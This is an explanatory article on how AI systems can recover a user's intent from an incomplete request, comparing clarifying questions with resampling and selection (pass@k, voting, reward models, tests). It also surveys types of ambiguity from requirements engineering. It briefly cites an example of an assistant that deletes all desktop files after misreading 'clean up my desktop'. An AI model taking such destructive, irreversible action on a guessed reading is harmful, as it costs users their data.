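# When to ask a clarifying question and when to resample: recovering what a user meant from an incomplete request

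## Two ways to handle an incomplete request

People rarely state everything they want when they ask an AI system to do something. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from programming: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list [1,2,3,2,4], one user expects [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of each number. Another expects [1,3,4], because the 2 appeared twice and should be removed entirely. A typical large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to write text and code, responds with a program that returns [1,2,3,4]. This is what the first user wanted, but the second user gets a program that runs without errors and looks right, yet returns the wrong list.

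Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. The same gap can arise when a user asks for a travel booking, an essay or an image. A *reading* is an interpretation that the wording of a request allows, and the request about duplicates has at least two. A system makes a *misreading* when it carries out a reading the user did not mean, and an *execution error* when it has the right reading but carries it out wrongly. For example, a program might remove a number only when it equals the number just before it. Given [1,2,3,2,4], it returns the list unchanged because the two 2s are not neighbours. This is an execution error in the code, since the result satisfies neither user.

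AI developers also distinguish between misunderstanding a request and making an error while carrying it out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives an example of misunderstanding the task in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. It lists errors such as a wrong medication dosage separately, as execution errors. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, classifies the complaints that software engineers make to a coding assistant. It treats "That's not what I meant" as a sign of a misreading and "It throws an error at runtime" as a sign of an execution error.

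A system can narrow the intent gap in two main ways. It can attempt the same request several times and deliver one of the results, or it can ask the user a question and add the answer to the request.

### More attempts at the same request

The first method is *resampling*, which researchers also call best-of-n. The system sends the same request to the model n times. The model generates each response partly at random, so the attempts usually differ. A *selector* then picks one attempt to send to the user.

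Resampling leaves the request unchanged between attempts. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) isolates this feature in an experiment on programs that have failed a test. In the resampling condition, the model gets the original instruction again with nothing added. Repair, the feedback condition, adds the failed program, the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. The expected output can supply information about the intended result that the user's wording left out, which a new sample cannot do.

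The selector can be almost anything that can choose, including the user. For programs, the system can run all n attempts on the same input and take the most common output, as in a majority vote. It can also run tests and discard the programs that fail. Another option is a scoring model. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes selection as a function that scores every response and picks the one with the highest score. The scores may come from a reward model trained to rate responses, or from a language model instructed to act as a judge. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) covers variants in which a checker accepts or rejects each candidate outright, or checks the same candidate several times and takes the majority verdict.

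To measure what resampling makes available, researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way of estimating it. For each problem the evaluator draws n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the number c that are correct, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

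before averaging over all problems. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k with p as the observed share of correct attempts, gives a biased estimate.

If a model writes ten programs for the duplicates request, seven might keep one copy of each number, two might delete every number that repeats, and one might crash. For the first user, c is 7 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/45, or about 0.93. For the second user, c is 2 and pass@2 is 1 − 28/45, or about 0.38. The ten programs are the same for both users, so the difference comes entirely from what each user meant.

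The formula holds only for independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns evaluators against applying it to a single program by setting n to the number of test cases.

Pass@k also doesn't measure how well a system selects among its attempts. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle that knows the tests in advance and always picks the best of the k attempts. Someone who uses a model to complete code as they type has no such oracle and usually no tests, and sees only one suggestion to avoid being overwhelmed. The share of problems on which a real selector picks a correct attempt is therefore at most pass@k. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the shortfall the generation-verification gap. A majority vote over the ten programs above would give both users [1,2,3,4], even though two of the ten were correct for the second user.

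### Adding to the request

The second method, *requirement refinement*, changes the request itself. The system finds something that the wording leaves open and asks the user about it. It then adds the question and the user's answer to the request, and the model makes its next attempt at this longer version. If something important is still open, the system asks again.

For the duplicates request, the clarifying question might be whether to keep one copy of a number that appears twice or remove it entirely. An open question like this, whose answer changes the result, is a *decision point*. The second user says to remove the number entirely, so their request is now complete enough to carry out. The first user says to keep one copy, which leaves the smaller question of which copy to keep. Keeping the first copy of 2 gives [1,2,3,4], while keeping the last gives [1,3,2,4]. The first user needs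 a second round of questions only if they care about the order and not just which numbers occur.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, put the loop into symbols. If S_t is the request after t rounds, q_t the next question and a_t the answer, then

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup (q_t, a_t).$$

Each informative answer rules out some solutions that fit the earlier wording, narrowing the candidates towards those the user would accept. The paper's example is a request for a function that searches a list for an item. One acceptable program returns true or false, another returns the item's position, and a third returns all the positions where it occurs. A question about the form of the output separates the first program from the other two, and a question about repeated items separates the second from the third.

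Test designs often impose a strict form of the loop. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of incomplete programming problems, requires the model at each turn either to ask exactly one question or to return its final code. After each answer, the model reconsiders the problem with the new information and chooses again.

Some methods rewrite a request without consulting the user. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a technique for choosing clarifying questions, mentions one such method, Specine. Specine uses the generated code to infer the specification the model seems to have followed, compares it with the original, and builds a corrected version for the next attempt. This can catch a model that has strayed from the wording, but it cannot detect a preference the user never expressed. Lahiri notes that only the user can confirm whether a specification is correct, though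 the user need not write one and can instead be asked to accept or reject a test case.

### Several readings, or a missing fact

Requests can be incomplete in two ways. Fang and colleagues open with a problem that gives two positive integers, A and B, and the instruction "Output the square of A + B." The writer may mean (A + B)² or A² + B. For A = 3 and B = 4, the first gives 49 and the second gives 13. Each reading leads to a complete answer, so a model can pick one and answer without any sign that the request was ambiguous.

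Other requests are clear but lack a fact needed to answer them. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a user who says Janet had some eggs and ate one, then asks how many she has now. The answer is the starting number minus one, but the problem can't be solved until someone supplies that number. A model that replies "eleven" has made up the starting number.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, distinguish the two defects by what is uncertain. When a request has several readings, it is unclear which problem the user wants solved. When a fact is missing, the problem is clear but information about the case is lacking. All three groups call the first condition ambiguity, and Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues reserve "underspecified" for the second. Using *underspecified request* for either defect is more convenient for a builder,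 who has to respond to both.

The difference affects where to look for help. Other sources can offer only clues to which reading the user intended, but a missing fact may be on record somewhere. Huang and colleagues give the example of medicine, where a doctor can order a test as well as ask the patient.

### Other options

An assistant can do the same with files. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a method for making tasks incomplete on purpose, includes the workplace request "Use the latest dataset." An assistant with access to the folder may be able to find that dataset by its date. It can also look in past conversations. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) benchmarks how coding assistants adapt to one user's ambiguities from session to session. Some gaps need no search. *LHAW* labels a missing detail benign when an AI agent reliably infers it from the rest of the task.

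An assistant can also state an assumption and go ahead, for instance by noting that it kept one copy of each number. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists this among OpenAI's guidelines, in the same entry as asking clarifying questions.

The assistant can also act and accept a correction. *The Verification Horizon* gives an example in which a user asks for a login function without naming a technique, the assistant picks one, and the user replies, "Use session-based authentication instead." The Qwen Team counts this reply as neutral because the user is stating a preference for the first time and the assistant broke no instruction. Correcting the assistant takes little effort when the work is easy to redo, but it comes too late for the user whose desktop files are gone.

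The system can also show the user several results and let the user choose. This is resampling with the user as selector, but it is also a question. A system that shows [1,2,3,4] beside [1,3,4] is asking whether to keep one copy of a repeated number or remove it entirely. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' formal treatment, if K solutions remain possible, the most informative question is "is it the first, the second, or the Kth?", because the answer always singles out one. They still advise against it because the user has to examine every candidate, which is quick for two short lists but could take an afternoon for ten long programs. A choice is also imprecise, because a user who picks the third program out of ten accepts everything in it, including details they never noticed.

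The two methods differ in whether the user adds new information. A majority vote or a scoring model works from the request as it stands. A user who picks a result, or who has written the tests used to pick one, supplies information that the request lacked, but this takes time and attention.

### Why most experiments use code

Most experiments on this choice use programming tasks, because running a program can expose a misreading without anyone judging the result. For example, the two readings of the duplicates request produce different lists on the input [1,2,3,2,4]. Comparing a program's text with a model solution would work poorly because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a vast range of programs can do the same thing. They therefore count a program as correct when it passes a set of tests.

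Tests also let researchers define what the imaginary user meant. Fang and colleagues start from complete programming problems, delete the information behind one to three decision points, and keep the original hidden tests. The deleted text provides the correct answers to the model's questions, and the tests show whether the final program does what the complete problem required. Recipes and holiday plans have no equally firm standard. Li and colleagues note that in tasks that depend on personal preference, no single question is the right one, so it is hard to score the questions a model asks.

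Tests cover a limited number of inputs, so a test suite in which no list contains a repeated number would pass solutions based on either reading of the duplicates request. The Qwen Team describes every such check as a proxy for intent, and adds that people often cannot spell out what they expect until they see a result that violates it. When researchers create a simulated user by deleting sentences from a finished problem, that user always has an exact answer ready. In that respect, asking questions probably works better in these experiments than in real conversations.

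## What resampling and questions can each fix

Resampling can correct execution errors, because a new attempt may succeed where an earlier one failed. It can't reveal which interpretation the user meant, since every attempt starts from the same request. Asking the user can reveal that, but it doesn't make the model better at carrying out the task.

### Why more attempts reveal nothing about the user

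Suppose 70% of the people who ask a system to remove duplicates from a list of numbers want to keep one copy of each number, and the other 30% want to delete every number that repeats. A system that has only the request can satisfy at most 70% of them, by always keeping one copy. If it writes a hundred programs and ninety keep one copy, that count shows only how often the system chooses that interpretation. The chance that the user wants every repeated number deleted is still 30%.

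The same argument works in symbols. Let x be the request, Z the reading the user means, and Y₁ to Yₙ the attempts. The model produces the attempts from x and from random numbers that have no connection to the user, so

$$P(Z=z \mid x, Y_1, \dots, Y_n) = P(Z=z \mid x).$$

A selector can process the attempts in any way, but given x, the reading Ẑ that it delivers is still independent of Z. Its chance of matching the user is therefore

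$$P(\hat{Z}=Z \mid x) = \sum_z P(\hat{Z}=z \mid x)\,P(Z=z \mid x) \le \max_z P(Z=z \mid x).$$

The sum is a weighted average of the shares of users who mean each reading, so it can't exceed the largest share, and no selector of this kind can beat the best single guess from the request. If one result suits several readings, the best guess is the result that satisfies the most users.

Here "the request" means all the input the system receives, including earlier messages and files. The bound doesn't apply to a selector that receives additional information, such as tests the user wrote.

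The data processing inequality from information theory is a general version of this result. It states that processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about its source. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) applies it to the chain from intent to prompt to output. The paper presents this as an analogy and doesn't calculate any amounts of information, but the inequality holds whenever the model works from the prompt alone.

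Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate what a clearer request can fix from what a better model can fix. They split a model's expected loss into three parts. For logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving the true outcome a low probability, the split is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[H(p_z)]}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[KL(p_z \,\|\, p)]}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{KL(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

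p_z is the distribution of outcomes once the intent z is known, p is the average of those distributions over the intents that fit the request, and q is the model's prediction. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. Revealing the intent removes the specification part, and improving the model reduces the epistemic part. Neither reduces the residual, the randomness that remains even when the request is clear, as with a coin toss.

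In the duplicates example the residual is zero, because each user wants one definite list. With users split 70 to 30, the specification part is 0.88 bits. A model that puts the odds at 90 to 10 adds an epistemic part of 0.22 bits. Better training could remove the 0.22 bits, but the 0.88 bits will remain until the user says more. Extra attempts don't change the request, so they can't reduce the 0.88 bits either.

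Better training has the same limit. Kobalczyk and colleagues describe the common approach of fitting a model to the average preferences of a population, so that it fills gaps the way most people would want. This works for users whose wishes are close to the average, but a user who wants something less common may get a wrong result however well the model is trained.

### Comparing the two methods with simple arithmetic

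An invented example shows when each method helps more. Let p be the share of users who mean the most common reading of a request, and s the chance that one attempt carries out the chosen reading correctly. Assume the system always chooses the most common reading unless told otherwise, the selector catches every execution error, and users answer questions truthfully.

A single attempt succeeds with probability ps, where p is the probability that the user means the common reading and s is the probability that the attempt has no execution error. Resampling eventually produces a correct version of the common reading, which raises the success rate to p. Asking a question establishes which reading the user means, so a single attempt then succeeds with probability s. Using both methods removes both kinds of failure.

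| Method | Success rate | p = 0.7, s = 0.8 | p = 0.95, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | ps | 0.56 | 0.475 |
| Resampling | p | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Question, then one attempt | s | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Question, then resampling | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Compared with one attempt, resampling adds p(1 − s) and a question adds (1 − p)s. The question's gain is larger by s − p, so a question alone beats resampling alone when s is greater than p. The question therefore helps more when the model is fairly reliable and the request is unclear. When nearly everyone means the same thing (p = 0.95) but the model fails half the time (s = 0.5), the question adds only 0.025.

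Resampling quickly approaches its limit in both cases. Its success rate after n attempts is p(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), which is 0.69 after three attempts in the first case and 0.92 after five in the second.

The gain from a question, (1 − p)s, grows with s, so a question helps more when the system executes well and can make use of the answer. In the first case, a question adds 0.24 to a single attempt but 0.30 to a system that already resamples. For the same unclear request, a question also helps more as models improve, because s rises while p depends on what users mean by those words.

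The result is sensitive to the assumed chance that an answer leads to the right reading. If that chance is only 85%, the question's success rate in the first case falls from 0.80 to 0.68, just below resampling. The calculation also leaves out the user's time and treats a question as a single step. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) likewise values a question by the improvement its answer makes possible, but adds that a question with little value of its own can lead to a useful one later.

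Real models don't always choose the common reading. If a model's attempts split 70 to 30 between the two readings, as users do, a single attempt matches the user's reading only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A majority vote over many attempts picks the common reading, which raises the match rate to 70%. Resampling can therefore reduce misreadings when a model's attempts vary, but it can't do better than always choosing the common reading.

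### Pass@k and the majority vote

Pass@k can hide this limit. If the split between attempts is still 70 to 30 and s is 0.8, each attempt has a 24% chance of giving the second user, who wants repeated numbers deleted, a correct program. The chance that at least one of ten attempts gives that user a correct program is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%.

A majority vote would usually give the second user the first user's program. On average, 56% of attempts return the first user's list and 24% return the second user's. If failed attempts all differ and ties break at random, a vote over ten attempts gives the second user the right program about 12% of the time, half as often as a single attempt would. With a hundred attempts, pass@k for the second user is almost 100%, but the vote almost never picks the right program.

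*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the vote converges on the model's most common answer as the number of attempts grows. If that answer is wrong but the model sometimes gives the right one, pass@k rises towards 1 while the accuracy of the vote falls towards 0.

The gap is large even on mathematics problems with a single correct answer. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at each of 500 competition problems. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the vote was correct on only 45%, and its accuracy barely improved after 64 attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which attempted problems of the same kind up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose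 from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the most that any method of selecting an answer improved, whether it used voting, a reward model or both, was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Voting still corrects many execution errors, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. In Bay and Yearick's data, the model was right in more than half its attempts on only 20% of the problems. On more than half of the problems that voting got right, the correct answer was therefore the most common one but not a majority.

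Execution errors scatter, but programs that correctly carry out the same wrong reading all return the same list, so their votes add up. Voting favors answers that many programs share, which filters out execution errors but protects a common misreading.

The attempts may at least show that a request has several readings. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), which tests code generation on ambiguous requirements, finds that models often write incompatible programs for the same prompt. A system can use these differences to choose a question to ask, but they don't show which program the user wants. Sometimes every attempt shares the same wrong reading, so no selector can find a correct program among them.

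### Tests written from the request

Tests can pick out a correct program even when it is rare, which a vote can't do. But someone has to decide what output a test should expect. A model that reads the duplicates request in the common way will write a test that expects [1,2,3,4] for the list [1,2,3,2,4]. That test rejects every program the second user would accept, so for that user, selecting with it is worse than picking an attempt at random.

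Model-written tests can also be wrong when the request is clear. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), four models wrote tests from docstrings, the short descriptions attached to functions. Between 16% and 18% of the tests asserted behaviour the models had made up. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) warns that tests from language models may be biased towards catching the mistakes such models typically make and may miss the more varied mistakes of human programmers.

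Even a benchmark's own tests miss errors. The same paper reports on model-written solutions that had passed the private tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems. When these solutions were submitted to the programming site LeetCode, it found errors in 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) states that the main risk of generating tests automatically is trusting passing tests too much, and that writing a correct specification still requires a human.

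False passes limit how accurate resampling can be. With unlimited attempts, a system that delivers the first program to pass will nearly always deliver something, and its accuracy is the chance that a passing program is correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this chance by running programs that had passed the original tests of two coding benchmarks on much larger test suites. The weaker a model was on single attempts, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Some models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, however many attempts they made.

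Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each false pass. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even with free computation. This is because a model solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When errors did little harm, the best limit varied widely between models, so five is not a general rule.

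Some of these false passes may be misreadings. Stroebl and colleagues note that the benchmark tasks often don't specify how to handle unusual inputs. In one task, some programs failed the larger test suite because they raised an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list.

The opposite problem occurs in CodeContests, a set of competition problems that Brown and colleagues used. Of 122 problems, 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct in the dataset, sometimes because the problem allowed several outputs but the tests accepted only one. A model that keeps trying may eventually produce the accepted output, and the benchmark will record a success. But the tests supplied the information that picked out this output. Resampling can recover unstated intent in this way only if the selector already has that information, and a deployed assistant has no hidden tests from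 its user.

### Scoring models

A reward model learns from people's ratings of responses, so it has information about what users tend to want. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people rated the same pairs of responses. The raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. In a hand-labelled sample of these disagreements, 20% of those from the first dataset and 22% of those from the second involved an underspecified prompt.

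One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other printed a database command line and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt. In such cases, where people disagreed about which response was better, the reward models generally favoured one about as strongly as when people agreed, even after training on every individual rating.

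Zhang and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of scores instead of a single one, and these were better at recognising pairs of responses that people disagree about. A system could use these predictions to identify when a question might be worthwhile, but not to work out which response the current user prefers.

Zhang and colleagues found that language models acting as judges also pick clear winners where people disagree, and that they can penalise a response for asking the user to clarify an underspecified prompt. If one of ten attempts asks a sensible question, such a judge may discard it in favour of a confident guess.

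Scoring models can also get worse at picking correct answers as the number of attempts grows. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain that the outcome depends on how the best-scoring correct response compares with the best-scoring wrong one. Correct responses may score higher on average while the scores of wrong responses vary more. A correct response then tends to be picked when there are few attempts, but as attempts are added, a wrong one eventually scores high enough to be picked instead.

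If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the crossover comes at roughly

$$n^\star = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c},$$

where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If correct responses score one point higher on average and the standard deviation of wrong ones is 0.5 points larger, n* is about 7. With a difference of 0.3 points it is about 260. A small change in the reward model can therefore make a large difference to how many attempts are useful.

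Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more. Accuracy when selecting by score often improved more slowly than pass@k, and sometimes levelled off or fell. A rule that estimates n* from the scores and stops early improved accuracy in the cases where more attempts lowered it.

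Other work finds that the benefit of extra attempts depends on how good the scores are. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which more attempts steadily reduce the error if the reward is close enough to the truth. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a variant of best-of-n that penalises responses the model was unlikely to produce, and so selects fewer wrong answers with inflated scores.

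Neither remedy helps a user who meant something unusual. A reward that reflects average preferences differs greatly from what that user wants. A penalty on unlikely responses would also count against the second user's program, because most attempts keep one copy of each number.

### When resampling is the better choice

The case for resampling is strongest when the request is clear, the task is hard and a reliable check exists. Mathematical proof is the best example. A formal statement specifies what to prove, and Stroebl and colleagues point out that a proof checker never accepts a wrong proof. The system can therefore keep trying until it succeeds, and asking the user a question would add nothing.

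Software repair can come close to this. Brown and colleagues tested resampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in software projects, and used each project's tests to check the results. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of the problems for $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. The tests gave inconsistent results on 11.3% of the problems, but such large gains still show that many of the first failures were execution errors.

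*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) provides data for directly comparing more attempts with a complete request. Richter and Papadakis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 original programming tasks and versions with ambiguous or missing requirements. The middle column below shows pass@25, which assumes a selector that always picks a correct attempt if there is one.

| Tasks | Underspecified, 1 attempt | Underspecified, best of 25 | Original, 1 attempt |
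|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 44.0% | 52.1% | 79.7% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 39.1% | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.9% | 93.9% | 92.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.5% | 39.0% | 30.8% |

MBPP+ problems are short and fairly easy, and one attempt at the complete request beats 25 attempts at the unclear one by a wide margin. The result reverses on LiveCodeBench, where the problems are hard even when complete. Richter and Papadakis also note that examples of inputs and outputs in LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+ partly make up for the missing details. The arithmetic with p and s predicts this pattern.

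The figures for 25 attempts overstate what resampling can fix, because no real selector is perfect. The figures for the original tasks overstate what questions can fix, because they assume that the user's answers restore every missing detail. The gaps in the modified tasks were also introduced deliberately, and real users may leave out different things.

Another argument for resampling is that extra computation can help a model work out what the wording implies. A model that misses a phrase in the request may take it into account on a second attempt or after longer reasoning. This is consistent with the information argument, by which no system can beat the best guess from the request. A real system may fall well short of that guess, and more computation can close the gap.

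*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trains a model to identify the possible readings of a question and answer each one in a single reply. On two sets of ambiguous questions, this did better than a system that asked the user to clarify and then answered. Asking without first reasoning about the possible readings worked poorly, so computation can improve clarifying questions as well as answers.

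This is consistent with the information argument, because a reply with several labelled answers leaves the final choice to the user. Choosing among results works better for short answers than for long programs.

Richter and Papadakis give an example in which computation alone is unlikely to help. The task is to return the maximum value in a list of integers, decimal numbers and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal, which is a sensible reading. The tests showed that the task's author wanted the largest integer, but the description didn't include that requirement.

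## Recognising which kind of ambiguity a request has

A request can allow several readings or lack a fact, but choosing a remedy requires finer distinctions. Requirements engineering, the discipline of finding out and recording what software should do, has a detailed vocabulary for these distinctions. Requirements engineers mostly write in ordinary language, so their readers face much the same problem as an AI system interpreting a user's request.

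### Types of gap

*From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003), a handbook for people who write requirements and contracts, describes four classes of linguistic ambiguity. Lexical ambiguity occurs when a word has several meanings, and syntactic ambiguity occurs when a sentence has several grammatical structures. Semantic ambiguity can remain when the words and grammar are clear, often because "every", "a" or "not" can apply in more than one way. Pragmatic ambiguity depends on context, as when a pronoun could refer to two things.

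The handbook also covers vagueness. A requirement is vague if nobody can tell how to measure whether the software meets it. Other requests leave out information, contradict themselves, or depend on *tacit knowledge*, which the user has but doesn't state. In the table below, the aircraft, response time and pump examples are adapted from the handbook, and the others are invented.

| Type | Example | What it leaves open |
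|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "Delete the customer's address." | Postal or email address |
| Syntactic | "Alert us to aircraft that are non-friendly and have an unknown mission or may enter restricted airspace within 5 minutes." | Whether a friendly aircraft can trigger the alert |
| Semantic | "Send every customer a discount code." | One shared code or one each |
| Pragmatic | "Copy the files into the folders, then rename them." | Whether to rename the files or the folders |
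| Vagueness | "The response time must be fast." | How many seconds are acceptable |
| Incompleteness | "Send a reminder before the appointment." | How long before |
| Contradiction | "Usernames must be unique. Let two people choose the same username." | Which rule gives way |
| Tacit knowledge | "Stop the pumps if the water stays above 100 metres for over 4 seconds." | How to measure a level that waves keep changing |

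In the aircraft rule, a small difference in grouping changes what a program does. If N means non-friendly, U an unknown mission and R a possible entry into restricted airspace, the first reading is N and (U or R), and the second is (N and U) or R. A friendly aircraft about to enter the airspace triggers an alert only under the second. Berry and colleagues suggest test cases as one way to make a requirement clearer, but a test case helps only if the readings give different results on it. Their test of a non-friendly aircraft five minutes away can't separate these readings, because it triggers the alert under both.

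The pump rule is harder to recognise as ambiguous, because a reader has to know that there are waves. Its author could have meant the mean level over the last four seconds, the median, the root mean square (the square root of the average squared level) or the minimum, which the software engineers assumed. Suppose waves make the level swing evenly between 99 and 105 metres. The mean, the median and the root mean square are all about 102, so a program that uses any of them stops the pumps, while the engineers' program keeps them running because the minimum is 99.

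Berry and colleagues admit that they also saw only the minimum reading, because the surrounding text didn't mention waves and all four readings are the same in still water. They call this *unconscious disambiguation*, in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) likewise warn that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without knowing it.

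An engineer who notices an ambiguity can learn more than the answer to the immediate question. Asking how to measure the water level in a tank, the engineer may learn about waves that could affect other parts of the design. The customer had no reason to mention the waves because they are obvious to someone who works with the tank. For a similar reason, Berry and colleagues recommend that an engineer restate the customer's request in different words, so the customer can spot the ambiguity.

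Some details that a request leaves open don't need to be clarified. Berry and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from *generality*. "We finally reached the bank" is ambiguous, because it works only if speaker and listener both mean a river bank or both mean a financial one. "Sue is visiting her cousin" is general, since the listener can understand it without knowing whether the cousin is male or female. A request to sort a list is likewise general about the sorting algorithm, and asking which one to use wastes the user's time if they care only about the sorted list.

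The types also overlap, and strict grammar can mislead. By the handbook's rules, "I only smoke Winstons" means that the speaker does nothing with Winstons except smoke them, but almost everyone who says it means that they smoke no other brand. Berry and colleagues note that two people who both ignore the rule understand each other, while a strict reader may misunderstand a casual writer. An assistant that reads requests literally can therefore misread one that an ordinary reader would understand.

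### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

A sentence with several possible meanings causes no trouble if every reader picks the same one. Chantree (2007), in *Identifying nocuous ambiguity in natural language requirements*, calls such ambiguity innocuous. Ambiguity is *nocuous*, or harmful, if readers interpret the sentence differently. Chantree argues that human perception is the only valid criterion for ambiguity, so a list of grammatical structures isn't enough to identify it.

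In Chantree's model, harmful ambiguity is either unacknowledged or acknowledged. When it is unacknowledged, readers choose different meanings without noticing the others. When it is acknowledged, they recognise that the text has more than one meaning, although a new reader may still see only one. An assistant can ask about an ambiguity it has noticed, but it has no reason to ask about an unacknowledged one.

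To measure the difference, Chantree studied sentences in which the scope of "and" or "or" is unclear, using examples from a collection of requirements documents. A group of judges interpreted the examples in questionnaires, and Chantree compared their readings. An adjustable *ambiguity threshold* sets how much disagreement to tolerate.

Suppose ten people read the request "Export inactive users and groups." Nine think that "inactive" applies to both, and one thinks that it applies only to users. The request counts as harmless if the threshold is 80% agreement, but at 95% it counts as harmful and someone should rewrite it. Chantree suggests a low tolerance for ambiguity in safety-critical systems, where a rare misreading can do great damage. An assistant could apply the same principle by accepting a likely reading when it formats a report but confirming it before it deletes an account.

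Chantree also tried to predict the judges' verdicts automatically, using clues such as word forms and statistics on how words occur in general text. With suitable thresholds, the combined clues improved accuracy by 28% over simple baselines. So software can sometimes recognise harmless ambiguity from language alone, although this method covers only one type of ambiguity.

Counting a sentence's possible grammatical structures is a poor substitute for asking people how they understand it. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010), a case study of a failed software project, sampled 102 of the project's 279 requirements. An automatic parser, which works out the grammar of a sentence, found more than one structure for 94 of them and an average of 33 structures per requirement. But three experienced professionals, working independently, agreed on the meaning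 of 36 requirements, had two interpretations of 41 and had three of the remaining 25.

Two software engineers also checked the sample against the handbook's types. They found vagueness in 58 requirements, language errors in 32, and unclear "and" or "or", the type Chantree measured, in only 11.

Readers can agree on what a request means and still be wrong. De Bruijn and Dekkers point out that their reviewers may have understood a requirement differently from the customer. If all ten readers of the export request think "inactive" also applies to groups but its author meant it to apply only to users, the ambiguity looks harmless but still leads to the wrong file.

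### How much damage ambiguity does

The project de Bruijn and Dekkers studied is the best-documented case against treating ambiguity as a leading cause of failure. About 80 people worked on it for more than 40,000 hours, against an original estimate of 10,000. It ended in May 2009, after an independent test team found over 100 blocking issues, many of which the contractor blamed on ambiguous requirements.

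De Bruijn and Dekkers traced the causes of 40 serious issues, five chosen because they already looked likely to come from ambiguity and 35 chosen at random. They attributed an issue to ambiguity only if the software satisfied the requirement under one valid reading, the testers rejected it under another, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute.

| Cause | Issues |
|---|---|
| Incorrect implementation | 27 |
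| Missing requirement | 5 |
| Feature present, but testers didn't find it | 3 |
| Issue not reproducible | 3 |
| Ambiguous requirement | 1 |
| Request for a new feature | 1 |

The one ambiguous requirement was that batch programs finish "within a reasonable time frame". The developers spent about 550 hours making the programs faster, roughly 2% of the budget overrun. Even then, it was still unclear what speed the customer would accept.

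Only one of the 40 issues came from ambiguity, but the sample is small. If that issue was one of the five suspected ones, then none of the 35 random ones came from ambiguity. By a standard calculation, the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. At that rate, ambiguity could account for several of the project's serious issues, though not most of them.

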